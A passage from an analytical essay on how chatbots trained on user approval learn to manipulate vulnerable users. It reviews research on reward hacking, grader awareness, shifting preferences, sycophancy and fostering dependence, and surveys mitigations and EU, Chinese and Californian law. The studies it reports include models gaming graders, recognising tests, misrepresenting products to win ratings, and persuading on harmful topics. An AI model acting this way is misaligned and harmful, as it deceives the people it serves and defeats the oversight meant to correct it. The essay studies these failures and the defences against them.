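The evidence for the third step is fairly new. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it is working on. The company considers this harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting round safeguards that rely on monitoring or training, and warns that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, describes a model that applied theory of mind to graders instead of users, reasoning at length about what "they would want me to think" they wanted. The post nevertheless expresses doubt that this model could coherently pursue a hidden long-term goal. A comment on another post, *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, reports that "exploitative grader awareness" increased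 during the training of recent Anthropic models, though a forum comment is weak evidence.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* tested the fourth step, with Cotra's argument in mind, by training models on tasks whose scoring they could exploit. The results were consistent with models learning to seek apparent success, but the behavior carried over only to tasks similar to the training tasks. The researchers found parts of this pattern confusing.

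Everyday experience also counts somewhat against the idea that models simply seek reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes the argument that a model that always pursued its score would be less trustworthy and generally less ethical than the ones people use. A reply calls this scepticism empirically wrong and says the evidence against it is growing. The two sides may partly be describing different situations, because a model could pursue its score when it expects a grade and behave well otherwise.

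Cotra's argument also depends on training leading a model to play the training game whenever doing so increases its reward. She considered the objection that training might naturally favour honesty, but replied that it would be rash to count on training being powerful enough to produce such a capable model yet too weak to find a strategy that consistently gets more reward. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, however, training sometimes missed a strategy that would have increased reward, though this might not hold for a much more capable model.

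Fitness-seeking AIs could also do harm without taking over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* identifies the main near-term risk as these systems trying to perform well only in ways that people can check. The lonely user can check whether a reply was kind, but he can't easily check whether a year of such replies left him with fewer friends.

### Preferences that a system can change

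Better checking would solve only part of the problem. A person can give a sincere and accurate account of what they want after the system has changed what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of situations the system can be in, A the set of actions it can take, and Θ the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function

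T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of the next situation and the person's next cognitive state, based on the current ones and the system's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the situation. R_θ is the score that the person would give in state θ. In the standard model there is a single R, but here the same action may score well in one state and badly in another, so anyone who wants to add up the scores must first decide which state's judgements to use.

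In their example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob would score exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who would score it at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and there are three rounds.

| Whose judgement counts | Total for exposing Bob in every round | What the system should do |
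|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment, starting in his natural state | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Expose him |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Expose him |
| Bob's at the start, if he starts in his natural state | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the start, if he is already a conspiracy theorist | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Keep exposing him |

If the system uses Bob's present preferences, it accepts one bad score to create a Bob who is easier to please. If it uses his future preferences, it doesn't even count the bad score, because only the opinion of the Bob it has produced matters. Using his initial preferences seems safer, except when he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The system then keeps him that way, and if he somehow changed his mind, it would ignore his new wishes and change him back. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help,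 since he would ask to remain a conspiracy theorist if he were still one.

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice without noticing. Recommender systems that add up clicks resemble the present-preferences rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles the future-preferences rule, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Training a model over many turns against a reward function learned beforehand resembles the initial-preferences rule. These comparisons rely on simplifications, and in RLHF an annotator who reads one reply has had little time to change.

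A rule against changing Bob would be too simple, because the same numbers could describe a boy who hates piano practice until his teacher gets him to enjoy it, and most people would approve of the teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective, since stories with the same formal structure can call for opposite judgements.

They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows only those courses of action π that satisfy

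EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total score as judged in state θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must consider the system at least as good as no system. This protects Bob, since his natural self would object to any exposure, but it would also stop the piano teacher. In many settings, only doing nothing would pass.

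Developers therefore face a trade-off. If they permit only influence that is good by every standard the person might come to hold, they risk building a system too cautious to help. They could instead decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, but then they risk permitting harmful ones. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

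The examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The model also scores where Bob ends up but can't directly represent a preference about how he gets there, which is an important part of manipulation. He might be happy to change his mind after reading good evidence but object to the same change if fear caused it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that letting people evaluate the change itself could capture autonomy better. This might remove some of the ambiguity, although influence can also change people's views about what influence is acceptable.

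### Why developers can't simply remove the inference

A model that couldn't infer what people leave unsaid would be less able to exploit them, but also much less useful. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of someone who writes "Help me file my tax return". They might want a tax adviser, help with the form or an explanation of how filing works. People often explain their goals to software poorly, so theory of mind could help with alignment by letting a model pursue what a person meant instead of what they typed.

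Teaching depends even more on inferring what people haven't said, because pupils who have misunderstood something often don't know that they have. A good explanation leaves out what the pupil already knows and starts where the confusion begins. Tact requires noticing distress that nobody has mentioned. In a crisis, the unstated part may be the most important. The user who felt great after a huge dose of Tylenol didn't say he was in danger, and a model that considered only his stated feelings might have congratulated him.

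The same abilities can harm people. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political biases. A model that can predict how the voter will feel about each answer can more easily give the pleasing one. Models have also given less accurate answers to users who seemed less able to evaluate them. A wrong inference is more serious when a model can act on it, for instance if it mistakes someone's frustration with their boss for a wish to resign and sends a resignation email.

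Removing particular inferences might not protect people. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot learned to target users by their favourite colour when nothing else distinguished them. Carroll and colleagues similarly compare ignoring a system's influence to trying to make a decision fair by hiding which group a person belongs to. The system can still affect people's preferences when its designers have chosen not to model them. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4 outperformed the average adult on its tests, and therefore calls for guardrails that reduce the risks "without quashing its potential benefits".

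Specifying what a model should do with an inference is harder. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with someone's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other over time. They call its failure "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions for short-term reward and harms the person's long-term well-being.

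Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, which they connect to people's needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). All three apply to the lonely user. Should the chatbot comfort him tonight, or encourage a phone call that will make him nervous but may help him in a month? If it helps him decide whom to call, how much of the decision is still his? If its company relieves his loneliness, when does it begin to replace the people he misses? The framework explains why his satisfaction tonight is a poor target, but it doesn't give developers a number to optimise instead. Any number based on his later opinion would bring back the problem with Bob.

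### Product harm or an early alignment failure

The whole problem might still be ordinary product harm, where a company chooses to reward engagement, its product learns to exploit customers, and a regulator should make it stop. Kirk and colleagues themselves compare manipulative social cues to dark patterns, which are app designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. People can object to a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye without having a theory of future AI. OpenAI also began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which looks more like a company recalling a faulty product than losing control of an AI.

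Cotra's argument partly supports this view. She expected basic safety measures to eliminate most everyday problems, including models that promote addictive behaviour in users. If she was right, companies could fix companion apps and still face the danger she describes. They might also become overconfident, because a model that had learned to please its raters would look safe.

Exploitation can be seen as an early alignment failure because it has the same structure as her argument. Training targets people's judgement, the system can influence that judgement, and a more capable system should be better at it. Carroll and colleagues add that undesirable influence would be hard to avoid even if companies set profit aside and designed their systems solely for users' welfare. Kirk and colleagues see a link to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down a system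 without resistance. A system is harder to correct when people can't bear to lose it, even if the system itself doesn't resist. Users of companion apps have reported heartbreak after changes to a chatbot and grief when a service closed.

Manipulation also weakens consumer protection by removing some of the evidence regulators rely on. Regulators learn about bad products from complaints, and a user who has become content with his dependence won't complain. They can still use other evidence, such as a company's records of what it rewarded in training.

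The two views are compatible for today's chatbots, and either would support a law against exploitative companion apps. They differ on what happens as models improve. If exploitation is mainly a product harm, it should depend on what companies reward and largely disappear when they reward something better. If it is a failure that grows with capability, more capable models trained with the same objective and the same raters should produce a wider gap between how well people think a model served them and how well it actually did.

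*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models exploited users more in one setting and less in another. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes testing whether models that seek reward more strongly are also harder to align. If they are, and if reward-seeking continues to increase, alignment may get harder over time.

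Good behaviour alone would be poor evidence for either view. Cotra warned that if developers train out each bad behaviour they find until they find no more, the model may have learned either to behave well or to recognise tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem. It mentions a program that seemed to be seeking a coin, its reward, but had learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

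A comparable test for the lonely user could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about raters, so that one copy believed they reward agreement and the other believed they reward candour. If both copies treated him equally well, the model's good behaviour would not seem to depend on pleasing its raters. If they treated him differently, better rewards might improve the model's behaviour for now, but that behaviour would still depend on what the model believed raters wanted. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on more capable models and compare the results with outcomes that the model couldn't persuade anyone to misreport, such as how often he sees his friends.

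## Which safeguards address which part of the problem

A chatbot can exploit a lonely user only if the model infers his loneliness, training rewards the model for using that inference, and the reply influences him. A safeguard may remove one of these conditions but not the other two. For example, deleting a user's stored history makes his loneliness harder to infer but doesn't change what training rewards.

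### Limiting and showing what the model infers

A company can limit the notes its chatbot keeps about users. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, such notes set 2% of users apart from the rest. Without them, the chatbot has to rely on signs within each conversation, which are often too weak to make targeting such a rare group worthwhile. Deleting only the sensitive notes would achieve less, since even a favourite colour can serve as a cue.

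A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations gives more generic advice, because it can't take into account that the user's sister lives nearby or that he finds phone calls hard. It also can't detect that he has talked to it every night for three months. A company could keep the facts that users ask it to keep and delete the model's guesses about their character, but it would still have to test whether this prevents targeting.

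A company could also show users what the model has inferred about them, as the TalkTuner dashboard did. If the lonely user sees that the chatbot has inferred that he is lonely, he can correct it or be more wary when it offers him company. But the display doesn't show how the model uses the inference. It would also often show people false information about themselves if the mood readings are as unreliable as those from the small models.

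### Taking approval out of the reward

The most direct way to stop rewarding feedback gaming is to leave user approval out of the reward. A company can instead reward correct answers and completed tasks, and use thumbs-down ratings only to find faults. It then loses an easily collected signal about qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as whether a reply was patronising. Paid annotators still have to judge many replies, and they have their own weaknesses, including a preference for agreement.

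Replacing the human judges with a language model doesn't solve this either. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the customer who rates a shopping chatbot. When this simulated customer rated each conversation straight away, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The timing of the rating mattered even without human judges.

Developers still use user feedback. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using ratings. In August 2025 it said that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, but does pay attention to whether people come back. Return visits are a better sign of usefulness than long sessions, but they can also result from dependence.

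### Feedback after the consequences are known

Liang and colleagues argue that a customer who rates a chatbot right after a conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. If the customer instead rates it after seeing the outcome, exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then generates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed, and the customer rates the conversation knowing that outcome. This model bases the outcome on the facts about the product, not on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by misdescribing the product.

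The score U measures how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,875 when $1,500 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Suppose ten customers need an 8K television and the shop has a suitable one for only four of them. A chatbot that exaggerates sells a television to all ten. The four score 1 and the other six score −1, for an average of −0.2. An honest chatbot sells to the four and tells the other six that nothing suits them. Those six score 0, so the average is 0.4. Suppose also that customers give a rating of 5 when they believe they have found the right television, 3 when they leave with nothing, and 1 when they discover they were misled.

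| Chatbot | Average rating right after the chat | Average rating after the outcome | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | 5.0 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Training on the immediate ratings would favour the exaggerating chatbot, and training on the later ones would favour the honest one.

The same thing happened in the simulations. Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average U was −0.71. When it was trained with simulated outcomes, its average rating was 0.41 and its customers' average U was 0.18. Most of the experiments used a much larger model to simulate the outcomes, but U still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated them.

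Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who tried to buy products that met an assigned requirement. Buyers rated the chatbot, then learned whether the product met the requirement. They then rated the chatbot again and could return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average U | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
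| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct false claims about a product. But the test was narrow, with ten shopping scenarios, prewritten replies and a requirement that the product either met or didn't.

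Slow harm is harder to catch because the simulation has to run for longer. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then comparing two chatbots after N steps misjudges the true difference between them by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Suppose a step is a week, γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible total is 10. If the evaluator sees only the first week (N = 0), the maximum error is 9. Seeing ten more weeks reduces it to 3.1, and seeing thirty more reduces it to 0.4. If a chatbot takes half a year to isolate someone, the simulator would have to predict half a year of that person's life. The researchers acknowledge that complex chains of events will need better simulations.

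The lonely user poses a more basic difficulty. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the customer believes about it, so the method can separate the outcome from the chatbot's influence. But the lonely user's outcome includes how attached he has become, which the chatbot's replies help determine. If he is content with his dependence six months later, a rating given in hindsight will be favorable. Hindsight ratings therefore protect people best when the chatbot has misled them about facts they will eventually discover, and less well when it has changed what they want.

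### Penalising changes to the user

Two proposals address changed wants directly. Both come from work on recommender systems, and their tests involved simulated users or toy environments, not chatbots.

In their 2022 study of preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues judge each recommended item by three sets of preferences. If r(u) is how well the item suits someone with preferences u, the system tries to maximise the total over time of

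r(u_now) + ν₁ · r(u_start) + ν₂ · r(u_natural).

Here u_now is the user's current preferences, u_start is his initial ones, and u_natural is those he would have developed if the items had been chosen at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two terms count. A system that made the user prefer whatever is easiest to supply would score well on the first term but badly on the others. With all three weighted equally, the results were as follows.

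| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained on current preferences only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The second system has the higher sum partly because it was trained to raise that sum. The first row shows that it also lost about 30% of engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it without being made to.

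A real company can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also estimated them from past choices, using a model trained on 7,500 simulated histories. A system trained against these estimates still scored far higher on users' true preferences than one without the penalty (15.52 against 3.36). The estimates ranked the two systems correctly, but they made the one without the penalty look much less harmful than it was, scoring it 7.17 instead of 3.36.

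The method needs a baseline, which is hard to define for a chatbot. Randomly chosen articles can serve as one for article recommendations, but random replies would be useless, and nobody knows how lonely the user would have been without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues intend the penalty to be cautious, so it also applies to welcome changes, such as a chatbot getting someone interested in the piano.

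Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't try to decide which changes are bad. They remove the reward for causing them. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The system is then rewarded only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Formally, an action a is scored by

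U(a, Z_ā),

the reward a would earn if the delicate part Z had developed as it would have under a default action ā.

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary system pushes the person in and earns 10 points. The path-specific objective calculates the robot's score as if the person were still standing there, so the robot gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, because it may respond to the change but has no incentive to cause it.

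The same calculation applies to the two replies to the lonely user, which earned invented rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose the reply about his old friend earned 0.5 for useful advice and 0.1 for the user's attachment to the chatbot, while the reply that keeps him talking earned 0.3 for usefulness and 0.5 for the attachment it creates. If attachment counts as 0.1 whatever the chatbot writes, the scores become 0.6 and 0.4, and training favours the reply about the friend.

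To do this, a developer would have to separate the two parts of the reward, which requires a causal model of how replies create attachment. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify such effects, so the developer has to add assumptions or rely on a simulation.

Removing the incentive may also not be enough. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the drift continued because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if people are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. A warm chatbot could make the lonely user dependent on it without being rewarded for doing so,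 because he has no one else to talk to.

### Testing the influence itself

Testers can look for manipulative replies before a model is released, whatever causes them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of undesirable behaviour. On average, the models showed the behaviour being tested in 48% of conversations, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Three of the models also judged all the replies, and the Gemini judge found bias towards Google's products in Gemini models' replies less often than the other two judges did.

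| Behaviour | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase | 79% |
| Fostering a false sense of friendship ("user retention") | 77% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

The overall average includes willingness to write harmful content, which needn't manipulate the user, and the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the average isn't a rate of manipulation. The figure for friendship is the most relevant to the lonely user, and it reached 97% for Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues also state that some models were explicitly designed to favour their developers' products. Their results can't establish this, since a model might equally have picked up the preference from its training data.

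All 14 models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Even with newer models, a chatbot that exploited only 2% of people would probably pass, because each test was a single prompt with no stored notes about the user. Outsiders also can't test a commercial chatbot with its private system prompt, as Kran and colleagues acknowledge.

The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models agree to persuade. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for 600 claims, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement of kidnapping. A simulated user replied, and another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. They reasoned that trying to recruit a terrorist is serious even if it rarely succeeds, and that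 testing such persuasion on people would be unethical.

GPT-4o refused on only 10–40% of the plainly harmful topics, and almost never after the researchers fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. After the researchers reported the worst cases to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

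This test covers a model that someone has told to manipulate. A model could refuse every such request and still have learned from its ratings to flatter vulnerable users. To detect that, testers would need to make a comparison like the one between the two versions of Mateo and measure what people believe or do afterwards. Detectors of manipulative wording mostly miss these effects.

### Whether users can protect themselves

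People who notice manipulation can resist it and give the reply a thumbs-down. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven short scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one people noticed the promotion of particular products, and the same number noticed simulated sexual intimacy. Only 19 noticed needless length and follow-up questions, and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

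The paper gives two inconsistent overall figures: participants recognised 310 of 374 manipulative replies (82.9%), but also about 7.5 of the 11 on average (68%). Either figure probably overstates what people would notice in daily life, because participants had a neutral reply beside each manipulative one and an interviewer asking about manipulation. All were under 30 and used chatbots regularly. Their self-rated understanding of AI had no clear relation to how much they noticed.

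Participants noticed when a chatbot broke a rule or wasted their time, but missed manipulation that resembled good manners. One found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised someone for stopping their medication. Several objected when a chatbot openly used personal details from earlier in the conversation, which gives companies some reason to let their chatbots use what they have inferred without mentioning it. Users would then have even less to notice. Teaching people to recognise manipulation would therefore help most against the crude kinds, which training chatbots on users' approval would tend to remove anyway.

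### Developers' own rules

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which the company must consider extra protections. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold concerns large-scale harm from misuse, so a companion app that makes a few thousand people more isolated might fall far short of it.

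In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its usage policies and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models should not flatter users or steer them towards the model's own agenda. Since October 2025, the Model Spec has also discouraged replies that foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which covers the case of a lonely user almost exactly.

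Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It says that Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and that influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This last condition is a good one, but it raises the same problem as Bob's case, because months of conversation may change what a person endorses.

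OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules address learned exploitation more directly than Google DeepMind's threshold does, because they apply to ordinary conversations, even when nobody is misusing the model. But a rule affects a model only through training, which also rewards other behavior that may conflict with the rule. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. In the experiments with simulated users, adding safety examples and filtering out harmful conversations didn't reliably stop the exploitation either.

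### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
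- It thereby causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" suggest that the ban can cover manipulation nobody planned. Recital 29, which explains the article, supports this reading because it doesn't require the company to intend significant harm. Such harm includes sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to finances, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But a company could argue that behavior its model learned from ratings isn't a "purposefully" manipulative technique. That argument seems to become weak once the company knows about the behavior and keeps selling the product.

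The European Commission has published guidelines on the bans. They are not legally binding, according to an official quoted in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. The guidelines treat subliminal techniques as inherently covert. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban still applies when people know about such a technique but can't resist it. A label that reads "this chatbot may try to keep you talking" would therefore not necessarily make the practice legal.

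Proving a violation would be difficult. A regulator would have to show that people decided differently because of the chatbot. One user's history can't establish that, but comparing users of two versions of the same chatbot could. Normally, only the company has the data needed for that comparison.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they aim to materially distort behaviour or have that effect, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't contain the word "purposefully", so it covers exploitation that a model learned in training more clearly than Article 5(1)(a) does. Its weakness is that the list of vulnerabilities leaves out loneliness and a tendency to trust whatever a chatbot writes. A lonely pensioner might still be protected because of his age.

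Article 5(1)(f) is the only one of the three that restricts inference itself. It bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whether or not anyone uses the inference to manipulate, but the Commission's guidelines limit it to inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It doesn't cover a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from the text of messages typed at home, because the text isn't biometric data and the user isn't at work or in education.

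China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. A provider whose model learned to do these things could deny having had that goal. But the draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. Because this duty depends on the user's condition rather than anyone's intention, it would apply even when the model had learned the behavior on its own. It would also require companies to make the same inferences about users that exploitation requires, and a company that built a good dependence detector to comply could use it to decide which users to keep talking.

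California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that the chatbot is not a person if a reasonable user could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to thoughts of suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. These duties apply regardless of what the model has learned, but none of them forbids manipulation or changes which behavior is rewarded in training. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but an adult who knew he was talking to a machine could not sue under this law just because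 it had persuaded him not to call his sister.
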